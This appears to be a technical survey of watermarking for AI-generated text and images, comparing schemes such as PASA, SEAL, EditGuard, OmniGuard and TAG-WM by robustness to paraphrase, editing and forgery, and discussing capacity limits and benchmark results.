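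Even a rewriter with the detector and the secret key removed the mark and kept the content in at most 39.7% of texts, compared with 65.5% for k-SemStamp. But the impossibility theorem assumes a rewriter that can check the quality of its work as it goes, and none of these rewriters could. Diaa and colleagues say their results don't extend to that stronger setting. They also used only one small model for the rewriting aimed at the schemes, and had models, not people, judge the content.

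### Sorting words by meaning

PASA, a scheme by Ai and He, marks tokens but bases the mark on their meaning. It sorts the vocabulary into four clusters of related tokens. The key and the clusters of the preceding few tokens determine a pseudorandom choice of cluster for the next token. If someone replaces a word with another from the same cluster, that position's score and the context for later positions stay the same.

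The choice follows the model's probabilities. Suppose the clusters have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and the scheme caps each at 0.3 to limit false positives. The keyed draw then picks the clusters with probabilities of 0.3, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program takes a token from the first cluster, whose probability exceeds the cap, and doesn't count it as evidence. The first cluster therefore still comes up 50% of the time. Within each cluster, the program picks a token using the model's probabilities.

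The detector estimates those probabilities with a smaller model from the same family, repeats the keyed draws and counts how many tokens match. It detected all unaltered news texts from Llama-2-13B at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the chat version of that model, whose wording is more predictable, it detected about 88%.

Each step is distortion-free, but repeated contexts are a bigger problem here than in a scheme that hashes exact tokens, because four clusters and a context of three tokens allow only 64 contexts. Longer contexts again make the mark more fragile. In a test that altered half the tokens, lengthening the context from three tokens to eight cut detection from 72.4% to 15.1%.

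The next table compares PASA with four other schemes, again at a false-positive rate of 1%, after a model trained to paraphrase had rewritten whole passages. The model changed the wording equally heavily in all three tests but reordered the text by different amounts. DAWA is the token-level scheme that PASA builds on.

| Scheme | No reordering | Some reordering | Heavy reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
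| Green list | 47.5% | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| Key sequence with edit distance | 40.5% | 29.5% | 11.5% |
| Adaptive | 47.0% | 43.5% | 13.5% |
| DAWA | 4.5% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| PASA | 59.0% | 56.9% | 53.8% |

Tests with random edits are a poor guide to whether a watermark survives paraphrase. In the token-replacement test with the stronger replacement model, the key-sequence scheme detected 87.0% of texts and PASA detected 80.4%. But the key-sequence scheme's alignment search can't align sentences that have been reordered. PASA uses only local context, so a sentence can move without losing most of its evidence.

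Results also depend heavily on the paraphraser. With a different one, PASA detected 91.5% of texts, Adaptive 84.0% and SIR 59.5%, while detection of SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, ranged from 2.0% after heavy reordering to 65.0% after the mildest of three paraphrasing attacks. Repeated paraphrasing lowers detection further. In earlier tests by Sadasivan and colleagues on passages of about 300 tokens from Llama-2-13B, detection of the key-sequence scheme at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 98.8% before paraphrasing to 53.2% after one pass and 26.4% after five.

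Ai and He's detection rates can't be compared directly with Diaa and colleagues' removal rates. When a detector misses 46% of heavily paraphrased texts, some of those texts may no longer mean what the originals did, and Diaa and colleagues would not count them as successful removals.

These experiments also don't show how the schemes behave at very low false-positive rates. Diaa and colleagues set most of their thresholds using 1,024 human-written texts, so only about ten of those texts determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. At 1%, rewriting aimed at k-SwordStamp removed its mark from 20.6% of texts, nearly twice as many as at 5%.

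## What do SEAL and EditGuard show about robust image watermarks?

A watermark that survives every edit can embarrass the company that owns it, because if someone pastes an offensive object into a watermarked picture, a robust detector will still attribute the result to the company's model. The same can happen with text when someone adds "not" to a watermarked sentence. SEAL and EditGuard are image schemes designed to detect such changes as well as survive them. Li and colleagues cite both as practical evidence for their theory of the trade-offs in watermarking.

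### How SEAL ties the mark to what a picture shows

Most initial-noise watermarks put a keyed pattern into the noise and later look for it, regardless of what the picture shows. *SEAL* (Arabi, Witter and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the pattern from the picture's meaning, so the detector accepts it only on a picture with similar content.

SEAL has to choose the noise before the picture exists, and the detector later receives the picture without its prompt. SEAL therefore first generates a draft image from the user's prompt and ordinary random noise. A captioning model describes the draft, and an encoder turns the caption into an embedding.

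The program then divides the noise for the final image into 1,024 patches. For each patch, the secret key determines seven random planes through the origin of the embedding space. The program records which side of each plane the embedding lies on, which gives seven bits, much as SemStamp does for sentences. It hashes these bits together with the patch number and the key, and uses the result to seed the random numbers that fill the patch. It then generates the image from this noise and the same prompt, so each request takes two generations instead of one.

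The detector captions the suspect picture, computes the caption's embedding and uses the key to calculate the noise that embedding would have produced. It also runs the generation backwards to estimate the noise the picture actually came from, then counts the patches where the two closely match.

The final picture's caption will differ somewhat from the draft's, so only some patches agree. Two embeddings at an angle $\theta$ lie on the same side of a random plane with probability $1 - \theta/180^\circ$, so all seven bits of a patch agree with probability

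$$\rho(\theta) = \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}\right)^7.$$

When two embeddings are 30 degrees apart, about 286 of the 1,024 patches should agree. That falls to about 80 at 55 degrees and to 8 at 90 degrees, where the embeddings have nothing in common. SEAL puts the boundary between related and unrelated pictures at about 55 degrees. With the threshold set to match, a picture at 50 degrees passes 99.8% of the time and one at 65 degrees passes less than 0.1% of the time.

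According to the supplement to *SEAL*, however, the experiments used a threshold of only 12 patches. Twelve matching patches are ample evidence that the noise came from SEAL. If each patch holds 16 of the 16,384 noise values, and inverting an unmarked picture gives something like fresh random numbers, a patch matches by accident about 7 times in 100,000, so an unmarked picture will usually have no matching patches. But a threshold of 12 is a lenient test of meaning. By the formula, it corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, and a forged picture at 75 degrees would still match in about 24 patches if the inversion were accurate.

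SEAL needs no database because its detector recomputes the pattern from the image, using only the model and the key. Other distortion-free schemes that give each image its own noise must keep a list of the patterns in use, search it and protect it.

SEAL images with similar content share some of their noise. A single SEAL image has the same distribution as an ordinary one, but two images whose embeddings are 30 degrees apart have identical noise in about 28% of their patches. Someone who collects many pictures of one subject could learn from the repetition. The provider can change the key from image to image, but the detector then has to try every key.

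### Copied noise and pasted objects

In one test, Arabi and colleagues gave the forger access to the image model. The forger inverted a watermarked picture to recover its noise, then generated a new picture from that noise with a different prompt. SEAL's AUC for rejecting such forgeries was 0.708. Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and WIND, a scheme that stores its noise patterns, all scored 0.000 because their detectors check for the noise that the forger copied. SEAL's result is still weak. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 6% of forgeries while wrongly rejecting 1% of genuine pictures.

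SEAL did better against forgers who had no access to the model's noise and instead slightly altered an unrelated picture so that its internal representation resembled a watermarked picture's. None of these forgeries succeeded on the 100 test images. Arabi and colleagues concede that a forger who guesses the original prompt, or chooses a similar one, has a better chance. But such a forger can only make pictures that resemble the original in meaning, which limits the harm.

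The SEAL paper tested pasted objects by placing a cat at a random position on each watermarked picture, scaled to between 30% and 60% of the picture's dimensions. Counting matching patches gave an AUC of 0.551, barely above guessing. The low score is surprising because, in the supplement, pasting a cat turned the embedding by 71 degrees on average and changed the bits of 96% of the patches. But the remaining 4% is about 41 patches, more than three times the threshold of 12, so such a picture could still pass as watermarked.

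A second check works much better. For each patch, the key holder tries all 128 combinations of its seven bits and keeps the one whose noise is closest to the recovered noise, which takes about 131,000 trials per picture. No combination fits well in the patches under the cat. The software then marks the worst-fitting 20% of patches and counts the clusters they form. Ordinary inversion errors form many small clusters, while a pasted object produces fewer, larger ones. This spatial test raised the AUC to 0.982.

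The supplement repeats the test with objects of different sizes. The AUC was 95.4% when the object covered 10% of the picture and 98.0% when it covered 40%.

### What the figure of 98.2% measures

Li and colleagues write that SEAL localizes edits with 98.2% AUC, while schemes like Tree-Ring score 0% on the same task. The 98.2% comes from the cat test, but the table in *SEAL* labels it as the AUC for detecting edits, which measures how well the spatial test separates edited pictures from unedited ones.

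A detector could recognise every edited picture and still get the location of the edit wrong. SEAL maps the patches that fit badly, and in a published example the high values fall where the cat is. But Arabi and colleagues report no score for how well the map covers the pasted object, such as the share of altered pixels it finds. The 98.2% is therefore evidence that SEAL can detect edits, but only indirect evidence that it can locate them.

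The schemes that scored zero have no test for edits, so their zeros do not show failed localization either. Their detectors accept an edited picture because the watermark survives in the unedited part.

### SEAL under ordinary changes

SEAL detected 89.6% of watermarked images on average after a series of common changes: a 75-degree rotation, JPEG compression at a setting of 25, a random crop to 75% with rescaling, blur, added noise and large changes in brightness. Arabi and colleagues describe this rate as comparable to those of some schemes and somewhat lower than those of others.

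An average over such different changes can hide a serious weakness. Perfect detection after five of the changes and 38% after the sixth would give the same average. Rotation and cropping are the most likely weak points, as they are for Tree-Ring. Arabi and colleagues suggest searching over rotations and positions, but their detector does not do this.

Regeneration did much less damage. After a generative model redrew the pictures, SEAL still detected its watermark in 98% of them, compared with 51% for the best of four other schemes and 5% for the worst. SEAL also withstood an attack that averages the difference between marked and unmarked pictures and subtracts the result. Its AUC stayed at 1.000 when the attacker averaged 5,000 pictures, whereas Tree-Ring's fell to between 0.21 and 0.31. SEAL's pattern depends on each picture's content, so averaging pictures of different things leaves no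 common pattern to subtract.

Even so, Arabi and colleagues say that SEAL is easier to remove than some existing watermarks. In an earlier version of the paper, they attribute this to a conflict in the design, since a scheme that reacts to a small pasted object will also tend to react to small changes that don't alter the content.

### EditGuard's two layers

EditGuard, a post-hoc scheme, reduces this conflict by hiding two marks in the image. One shows where someone has altered the image, and the other holds a 64-bit code that identifies the owner.

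The first layer of *EditGuard* hides one picture inside another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed that when someone alters the outer picture, the hidden one comes out damaged at almost exactly the same pixels. They therefore hide a fixed picture, a plain blue rectangle, that the detector can check against. The detector recovers the hidden picture and reports a change wherever a pixel differs from pure blue by more than a set amount.

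The second layer spreads the owner's bits redundantly over the whole picture so that they can survive an edit anywhere in it. The encoder adds the blue picture before the bits, because adding both at once did not work. Two decoders process the received picture in parallel, so the team could train each for a different degree of robustness. They trained the networks for the bits first and kept them fixed while training the rest. When they trained everything together, bit accuracy stayed at 49%, which is no better than guessing.

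The training used no edited pictures. The network learned to recover the blue picture despite compression and noise, and any other damage counts as an edit. Detectors that work without a watermark usually look for traces of particular editing tools and tend to fail on tools they were not trained on.

Zhang and colleagues scored how accurately the detector located edits, pixel by pixel. F1 combines the share of altered pixels the detector found with the share of its reported pixels that were altered. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the reported and true regions, divided by the total area they cover. Both scores are 1 for a perfect match.

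At 512 by 512 pixels, EditGuard's marked pictures had a PSNR of 37.8 dB. After Stable Diffusion repainted part of each picture, the decoder read 99.95% of the bits correctly, and the detector located the change with an F1 of 0.966 and an IoU of 0.936. The F1 was almost the same for four other AI editing tools and 0.896 for face swapping. A detector that does not use a watermark had an F1 of 0.694 on the Stable Diffusion edits, even after it was retrained on AI-edited pictures.

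Zhang and colleagues then degraded the edited pictures with Gaussian noise, Poisson noise and JPEG compression at qualities from 70 to 90. F1 stayed at or above 0.92, and bit accuracy at or above 97.7%. The network was trained on these same kinds of damage, so the tests give little evidence of robustness to other kinds, such as cropping and rotation.

### When a mark should break

The owner's bits should survive any change that leaves the image useful, while the blue picture should break wherever someone alters the content, because the detector uses the breaks to locate alterations. A high F1 therefore means that the blue picture broke where the content was altered and nowhere else, not that it survived editing.

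EditGuard combines the two results. If the bits match the owner's code and the blue picture is intact, the owner can trust the image. If the bits match but part of the blue picture is damaged, someone has altered that part of the image. If the bits don't match, either the image never carried the mark or someone has changed it so heavily that neither layer is readable.

In the last case a fragile layer gives no protection. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph can make the mark unreadable by damaging the whole picture. A forger who wants to put words or objects into a picture under the owner's name needs the mark to survive, and fails if the detector reports the altered part. So a scheme can be strong against forgers and weak against people who want to remove the mark.

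The fragile layer also has to tolerate harmless changes. Websites routinely recompress uploaded pictures, and a layer that broke each time would make nearly every picture look edited. Zhang and colleagues call a fragile layer that tolerates such changes semi-fragile. Whether a scheme qualifies depends on which changes count as harmless, and later tests found that the limit of what EditGuard tolerated was quite close to its training conditions.

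### OmniGuard

*OmniGuard* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with EditGuard, tested both schemes under harsher conditions. The table's bit accuracies and PSNR come from one set of 1,000 images, and its F1 scores come from another 1,000 that Stable Diffusion had partly repainted.

| Measure | EditGuard | OmniGuard |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR with both layers | 37.5 dB | 41.8 dB |
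| PSNR with the owner's bits only | 42.2 dB | 42.3 dB |
| Bits correct after an AI edit of the whole picture from a written instruction | 55.6% | 97.9% |
| Bits correct after an inpainting model redrew the whole picture | 61.7% | 98.8% |
| F1 for location, no further damage | 0.951 | 0.961 |
| F1 after JPEG at quality 70 | 0.912 | 0.938 |
| F1 after JPEG at quality 60 | 0.515 | 0.810 |
| F1 after a large change in brightness | 0.536 | 0.927 |

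EditGuard's F1 of 0.912 at JPEG quality 70 is close to the 0.920 in its paper. At quality 60, one step below the range the paper covers, F1 falls to 0.515. The detector compares each recovered pixel with pure blue, so once compression damages the whole blue layer, the detector reports untouched areas as edits.

The owner's bits fail when AI edits the whole picture. Accuracy is 55.6%, or about 36 of 64 bits, while guessing gets 32 on average with a standard deviation of 4. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the damage comes from the autoencoder, the part of the generator that compresses a picture before editing and expands it afterwards. They therefore passed half of the training pictures through an autoencoder and removed part of the mark from the other half. This takes 0.16 seconds per picture, compared with 3.7 seconds for an earlier method that runs the full editing process during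 training.

For the fragile layer, OmniGuard uses a trained network instead of comparing the recovered hidden picture with plain blue. The network receives both the recovered picture and the suspect picture, and learns to distinguish traces of an edit from those of compression. Because the detector no longer needs a nearly perfect copy of the hidden picture, the encoder can hide it more faintly. A picture of a sky with clouds is also easier to hide than plain blue, which left visible stripes but gave a slightly better F1 (0.975 against 0.961).

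These changes improve the PSNR by 4.25 dB, so the squared difference from the original picture is about 2.7 times smaller. OmniGuard also carries 100 bits instead of 64.

Unlike EditGuard, OmniGuard needs edited pictures for training. Its detection network trained on 20,000 of them, all edited with Stable Diffusion, so it could in principle depend on that tool, but it also worked on edits made with others. On pictures with a pasted-in region, its F1 was 0.913, slightly below EditGuard's 0.928. When an AI tool has edited the whole picture, OmniGuard still reads the owner's bits but tends to report the entire picture as altered. Zhang and colleagues accept this because their watermark responds to changed pixels and doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. They also say that if damage destroys the hidden picture, the detector does little better than one without a watermark.

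### Locating edits from the noise

*TAG-WM* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) moves both layers into the initial noise. The sign of each noise value encodes a bit of the owner's message, and its size encodes a bit of the locating pattern, which is 1 if the value is within 0.674 of zero and 0 otherwise. Half of all values from a standard bell curve lie within that range, so if both kinds of bit look random, the noise has its usual distribution and the pictures keep their usual quality.

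The detector inverts the picture and compares the recovered locating bits with the known pattern. About 14.5% of the bits are wrong even in untouched areas, because inversion is imprecise, and about half are wrong in altered areas. A small network learns to find the dense patches of wrong bits that mark an edit.

The scheme then uses the fragile layer to help decode the robust one. A 256-bit message appears 64 times across the 16,384 noise values, and a majority vote decides each bit. Copies in an altered area give random bits, so the decoder discards them before the vote. In tests with most of the background replaced, this let the detector trace 98.0% of pictures to the right user, compared with 8.4% for Gaussian Shading, which counts every copy.

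Chen and colleagues also compared their scheme with EditGuard on pictures that four AI tools had partly repainted. The next table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 2. The edits covered 30% to 70% of each picture. Tracing means identifying one of a million users at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

| | EditGuard, undamaged | TAG-WM, undamaged | EditGuard, degraded | TAG-WM, degraded |
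|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU for location | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.767 | 0.943 |
| Bits correct | 82.7% | 92.6% | 63.6% | 87.1% |
| Pictures traced | 48.5% | 99.0% | 13.9% | 91.4% |

EditGuard's bit accuracy is far below the 99.95% reported in its paper, and the size of these edits is a likely reason. Its shorter code explains part of its disadvantage in tracing. If the permitted error rate is divided among the million users, a match requires at least 59 bits of a 64-bit code to agree, or 92%, but only about 72% of a 256-bit code. A decoder that reads 83% of the bits correctly on average will therefore often fail to find a match with 64 bits but usually find one with 256.

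TAG-WM needs a generator whose steps the detector can reverse, so it cannot mark photographs. The locating pattern comes from a fixed seed, which Chen and colleagues say an attacker might exploit. They also say the scheme remains vulnerable to an attacker who distorts the whole picture to scramble the noise.

*StableGuard* (2025) uses a single mark to identify the owner and locate edits. Small added networks write it into the picture in the generator's last stage, which turns the compressed representation into pixels. The mark repeats across the whole picture, so the owner's bits survive a local edit, and the edited area can be found by where the mark is missing. Switching the added networks off gives an unmarked version of the same picture. The detector was trained on combinations of the two versions, with the unmarked one filling a random shape, so nobody had to label edited pictures by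 hand. It has separate branches for reading the bits, finding small irregularities and sharpening the edges of the altered region.

### Do SEAL and EditGuard escape the distortion budget?

Under a distortion budget $\Delta$, identifying one of $N$ users takes on the order of $\log N/\Delta$ symbols. A text that opens with two odd words can do it in fewer, but anyone can delete those words. In their paragraph on limitations, Li and colleagues respond that robust schemes also need fewer symbols in practice, citing SEAL and EditGuard as examples.

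Their table contradicts this. It classes both schemes as marking the whole image, while the escape depends on marking only a small part of it. They also write elsewhere in the paper that essentially no deployed scheme achieves the escape. The table is right, because SEAL fills all 1,024 patches with keyed noise and EditGuard hides its blue picture across the whole image.

SEAL avoids a distortion budget only because it is distortion-free for any single image, so the entropy of the noise sets its limit instead.

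EditGuard does distort the picture, and its locating layer accounts for much of the distortion. In the OmniGuard tests, its PSNR was 42.2 dB with the owner's bits alone and 37.5 dB with both layers, which nearly triples the squared error. OmniGuard's locating layer lowered the PSNR by only about half a decibel, so most of EditGuard's loss came from its design and not from any theoretical limit. (PSNR is also a different measure from the KL divergence in the theorem, so neither figure can be compared with $\Delta$ directly.)

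Neither SEAL nor EditGuard tests how much of the picture the decoder needs to identify a user as the number of users and the strength of the mark vary. SEAL's experiments did not identify users, though the supplement suggests giving each user a different key. EditGuard's tests compare two settings, 30 bits in a small picture and 64 in a larger one, without testing a range of strengths.

SEAL and EditGuard fit the footprint theorem better, but this is weak support for it. Both schemes mark the whole image, so they could locate edits even if the theorem were false. Only a scheme with a small footprint could contradict it. The tasks also differ, because the theorem is about finding the mark in a cropped piece, while SEAL and EditGuard search a whole image for places where the mark is missing.

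Li and colleagues conjecture that a layered scheme could combine the two advantages by pairing a low-overhead message that does not depend on $\Delta$ with a locating layer that covers the whole image. EditGuard also has a message layer and a locating layer, but both cover the whole image.

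## Is it capacity or robustness that limits image watermarks?

Robustness currently limits image watermarks more than capacity does. An image could hold more than a thousand times as many bits as most schemes embed, but rotation, a tight crop or an AI edit often makes even those few bits unreadable. The useful measure is how many bits can still be read after a given change.

### How many bits fit in a picture

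Researchers have asked since at least the 1990s whether capacity or robustness limits image watermarks. *Capacity of the watermark channel* (Barni, Bartolini and colleagues, 1999) estimated how many bits an image can carry when the mark changes the image's frequency coefficients in proportion to each coefficient's size.

In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) instead calculate capacity by counting images. A 256 by 256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers, three per pixel. A limit on PSNR sets how far the watermarked image may be from the original, and each image within that distance could stand for a different message. The capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of such images.

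At 42 dB, the typical error is about two steps on the scale of 0 to 255. Starting from a plain grey picture, an embedder can therefore shift each number by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Five choices encode $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, so the whole picture holds 456,509 bits. The embedder writes the message in base 5, one digit per number, and the extractor reads the digits back without error. Ordinary pictures hold less than grey ones, but Petrov and colleagues still find a capacity of over 2 bits per number at 40 dB, or about 400,000 bits, while robust schemes in the literature carry a few hundred bits.

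A watermark that has to survive changes to the image can carry fewer bits. Cropping or compression turns many different pictures into the same one, so the messages they encoded can no longer be told apart. Petrov and colleagues estimate that nearly 100,000 bits would remain even after the harshest crop they considered. This estimate could be too high or too low, so they also derive a deliberately pessimistic lower bound. At 42 dB, the bound is 26,273 bits after strong compression, 14,676 after a 30-degree rotation and 904 after the harshest crop.

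These bounds rest on several simplifications. They use PSNR as the only measure of visibility, and they cover only linear changes, so JPEG compression is replaced by a linear approximation. Each bound also covers one change at a time, whereas a real detector must handle many possible changes without knowing which one occurred. Finally, the bounds are calculated for images of 16 by 16 pixels and scaled up.

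The detector usually lacks the original picture too, so two different originals could lead to the same marked picture. Petrov and colleagues subtract at most 10,240 bits for this, the size to which a neural compressor can reduce such a picture, and call the effect negligible. That is small compared with 100,000 bits, but it exceeds the 904 bits guaranteed after the harshest crop, so combining the two worst-case figures leaves no guaranteed capacity after that crop.

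### Why the schemes use so little of it

To test whether real-world conditions explain the gap, Petrov and colleagues trained VideoSeal, a post-hoc scheme that normally carries 256 bits, on a single grey picture with no damage and only a PSNR limit. It learned to hide 512 bits, but at 1,024 bits it read only 89.6% of them correctly. A much simpler pair of networks, with one linear layer to write the message and one to read it, carried 2,048 bits without error at 40.4 dB.

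VideoSeal also embedded 512 bits in a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Sixty-four such tiles fill the larger picture and would carry 32,768 bits at the same PSNR, so the network was leaving most of the available area unused. This experiment shows the network's design limits its capacity, but it gives little evidence of how much capacity survives damage.

ChunkySeal, a scaled-up VideoSeal, is a more direct test. It hides 1,024 bits using an embedder with about 1 billion parameters, compared with VideoSeal's 11 million. On ordinary photographs, its PSNR was 45.3 dB, compared with 44.4 dB for VideoSeal. After a range of changes to the images, it read 99.2% of the bits correctly on average, compared with VideoSeal's 99.3%. The geometric changes were mild, with rotations of at most 10 degrees and crops that kept at least 77% of the picture.

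An older scheme had already reached ChunkySeal's density of one bit for every 64 pixels (1,024 bits at its working size of 256 by 256 pixels). Miller, Doërr and Cox, in *Applying Informed Coding and Embedding to Design a Robust, High Capacity Watermark*, hid 1,380 bits in pictures of 240 by 368 pixels. Their mark survived noise, filtering, contrast changes and lossy compression, none of which move the picture's content.

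### A change to the picture as noise

How much of an initial-noise watermark survives can be calculated more exactly, because any change to the picture worsens the detector's estimate of the starting noise. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) treats the error in this estimate as Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, added independently to each starting value. This separates the accuracy of the estimate, which depends on the generator, from the watermarking scheme.

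Suppose the scheme stores one bit in the sign of each starting value. If the noise flips the sign with probability $p$, Shannon's formula gives the most message bits that each stored bit can still carry:

$$1 - H_2(p), \qquad H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The starting values have variance 1, and for their signs $p = \arctan(\sigma)/\pi$. Gesny and Giboulot measured $\sigma^2$ on 100 images from each of three recent generators.

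| Generator | Unaltered | JPEG quality 80 | JPEG quality 50 | Contrast doubled | Centre crop to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sana | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1.94 |
| Z-Image Turbo | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.66 | 1.51 |
| Qwen | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 2.09 |

Sana generates a 512 by 512 pixel image from 8,192 starting values. Inversion errors flip the signs of about 14% of these values even if the image is unedited, which leaves room for about 3,500 message bits. JPEG compression at quality 50 raises the flip rate to 18% and reduces capacity to about 2,600 bits.

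Existing schemes fall far short of this limit, partly because of their error-correcting codes. Gaussian Shading repeats each message bit many times and takes a majority vote. At a flip rate of 18%, it would need about 63 copies of each bit to keep the chance of any error in the message below one in a million, so Sana's 8,192 values would carry about 130 bits.

A provider can use some of the spare capacity to protect against forgers who copy the noise pattern of a marked picture. SSB, Gesny and Giboulot's scheme for this, hides the pattern behind a secret rotation of the noise and stores bits in alternating bands of values instead of signs. In one setting, an observer who analyses correlations across many pictures learns nothing about the rotation. With that setting, JPEG compression at quality 50 would flip about 22% of the bits, which still leaves room for about 2,000 message bits on Sana.

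Gesny and Giboulot checked the theory by generating 500 Sana images with each of three schemes (Gaussian Shading, the pseudorandom-code watermark and SSB) and comparing the measured bit errors with the predicted ones. They concluded that the Gaussian model is valid, but this comparison used only one of the three generators.

The model fails for the half crop, however. At $\sigma^2 = 1.94$ the formula predicts that 30% of the signs flip and about 950 bits survive, yet Gesny and Giboulot report that no current initial-noise scheme withstands such a crop. The difference between two unrelated random values, each with variance 1, has variance 2. Since the measured variance is close to 2, the recovered values are probably unrelated to the originals, as happens when a detector loses alignment. Half of the signs would then be wrong, and no bits would survive.

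### From surviving bits to users

*TRACEMARK* turns Shannon's formula into a quick test of whether a damaged mark can still identify its user. If a scheme writes $k$ bits and the reader gets a share $p$ of them wrong, the margin for $N$ registered users is

$$M = k\,[1 - H_2(p)] - \log_2 N.$$

With $k = 64$ and $p = 0.3$, $H_2(p)$ is 0.881, so about 7.6 bits survive. Identifying one of 100 users requires 6.6 bits, which leaves a margin of about 1 bit. Identifying one of a billion requires 29.9 bits, about 22 more than survive.

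ChunkySeal's larger message is a real gain under moderate damage. After JPEG compression at qualities of 50 to 80, ChunkySeal read 98.8% of its bits correctly and VideoSeal 99.7%. By the same formula, that corresponds to about 927 surviving bits for ChunkySeal and 249 for VideoSeal.

A positive margin doesn't guarantee success, because the formula assumes that each bit flips independently. Real damage often corrupts neighbouring bits together, and its severity varies from image to image.

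### Does the number of bits matter, or the area of each bit?

Adding message bits normally leaves less of the picture for each one, so a fall in robustness could come from the larger message or from the smaller area per bit. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) tried to separate these causes in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*. Their scheme divides a 256 by 256 pixel picture into square blocks and writes one bit into the brightness of each, so larger messages mean smaller blocks. They also built a version that stores four bits per block as different shades of grey, which quadruples the message without shrinking the blocks.

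The networks were trained only on undamaged pictures, then tested on 1,000 photographs. The table gives the percentage of bits read wrongly. Random guessing would get 50% wrong.

| Message | Block width | Bits per block | Rotation by 10° | Crop keeping 80% | JPEG quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 32 pixels | 1 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 11.1% |
| 256 bits | 16 pixels | 1 | 44.0% | 37.3% | 19.3% |
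| 1,024 bits | 8 pixels | 1 | 49.1% | 46.1% | 36.7% |
| 4,096 bits | 8 pixels | 4 | 49.8% | 48.8% | 44.9% |
| 16,384 bits | 2 pixels | 1 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 45.3% |

A 10-degree rotation moves a point at the middle of the picture's edge by about 22 pixels. That is less than the width of a 32-pixel block but nearly three times the width of an 8-pixel block, so the extractor reads the wrong block. By Shannon's formula, the 64-bit mark keeps about 15 bits after this rotation, the 256-bit mark fewer than 3, and the 1,024-bit mark less than 1. In this design, a larger message leaves less information after rotation. (Blocks near the centre move less, so a decoder that allowed for this could recover somewhat more.)

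Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that block size, not the number of bits, decides how well a mark tolerates such shifts. Quadrupling the message at a block width of 8 pixels raised the error after rotation only from 49.1% to 49.8%. But as they acknowledge, the error was already at chance level in both versions, so the extra bits could hardly have raised it further. A better test would put several bits in 32-pixel blocks, where the one-bit version still works.

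In their own data, the number of bits also matters when the blocks stay in place. After the brightness was halved, 0.03% of bits were misread in the version with one bit per 8-pixel block and 22.5% in the version with four, because telling many shades of grey apart requires a cleaner signal than telling light from dark.

How much an edit changes the picture overall is a poor guide to how much it damages the watermark. Halving the brightness and cropping to half the area each reduced the PSNR to about 12.2 dB, but the 64-bit mark had 0.01% of its bits wrong after the brightness change and 49.3% after the crop. Across 31 edits, the rank correlation between PSNR and bit errors was −0.06.

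### Retraining the reader

Developers often respond to a weakness by training the extractor on the change that causes it. Bistroń and Piotrowski tried this with the 64-bit scheme, keeping the embedder fixed, but training on rotations barely helped. The error after a 5-degree rotation, which was within the training range, fell from 2.1% to 1.8%, and after 30 degrees the extractor still did no better than chance.

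Training the extractor on compression increased its error from 28.8% to 39.5% at JPEG quality 75, and from 10.9% to 20.3% after light video compression. The same kind of training reduced the error after blur from 1.6% to 0.01%, so the extractor was able to learn. The proposed explanation is that compression destroys information that the embedder never learned to protect and that no extractor can restore. The experiment covered only one extractor design.

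ChunkySeal suggests that the embedder can learn to protect the message. After rotations of up to 10 degrees, it correctly read 98.3% of its 1,024 bits, while the block scheme with the same message length did no better than chance at 10 degrees. VideoSeal, on which ChunkySeal builds, trains its embedder and extractor together on damaged pictures. The block scheme therefore fails partly because of how its developers trained it, and its failures don't set a limit for every 1,024-bit mark.

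A provider can usually make a mark more robust by embedding it more strongly, but high capacity limited this option in these experiments. At 64 bits, increasing the strength by half lowered the error at JPEG quality 75 from 28.8% to 24.6% and reduced PSNR by 3.5 dB. At 16,384 bits, the original strength was the only one of six at which the extractor read undamaged pictures with at most 0.1% errors. A stronger mark pushed too many pixels past the limits of black and white, and a weaker one was too faint to read.

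### Thirty-two schemes in one benchmark

These experiments cover a few related designs, while *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 schemes, 26 post-hoc and 6 built into generators, under 34 kinds of change. It used 1,000 images from each of two collections and processed more than 2.8 million images in all. The changes include ordinary edits, regeneration, tools that smooth out hidden patterns, and methods designed to remove watermarks.

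The benchmark's main measure is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. For schemes that embed a message, the detection threshold is calculated by assuming that an unmarked picture gives random bits. This assumption wasn't checked on large numbers of unmarked pictures, so a scheme whose extractor favours certain messages could have a false-positive rate above 0.01%.

At this rate, the share of bits that must match falls from 84% for a 32-bit message to about 62% for 256 bits and 56% for 1,024. Abud and colleagues found that robustness improved with message length up to a point. But ChunkySeal, with 1,024 bits, did no better overall than PixelSeal or VideoSeal with 256, even though it needed a smaller share of bits to match.

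The results differ greatly by type of change:

| Type of change | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Moderate compression, blur, brightness changes, small crops | Many recent schemes survive |
| Rotation by angles other than multiples of 90° | Many otherwise robust schemes fail; those that restore alignment do better |
| Regeneration | Post-hoc marks suffer most; some initial-noise marks largely survive |
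| A second watermark from the same scheme | Usually overwrites the first unless the scheme uses keys |
| A second watermark from a different post-hoc scheme | Most marks survive, and initial-noise marks are almost unaffected |

StegaStamp was the most robust post-hoc scheme overall, but it altered the pictures much more visibly than its closest rivals. InvisMark was the least visible of the schemes that offered the best robustness for a given visibility. No scheme withstood every type of change to the image.

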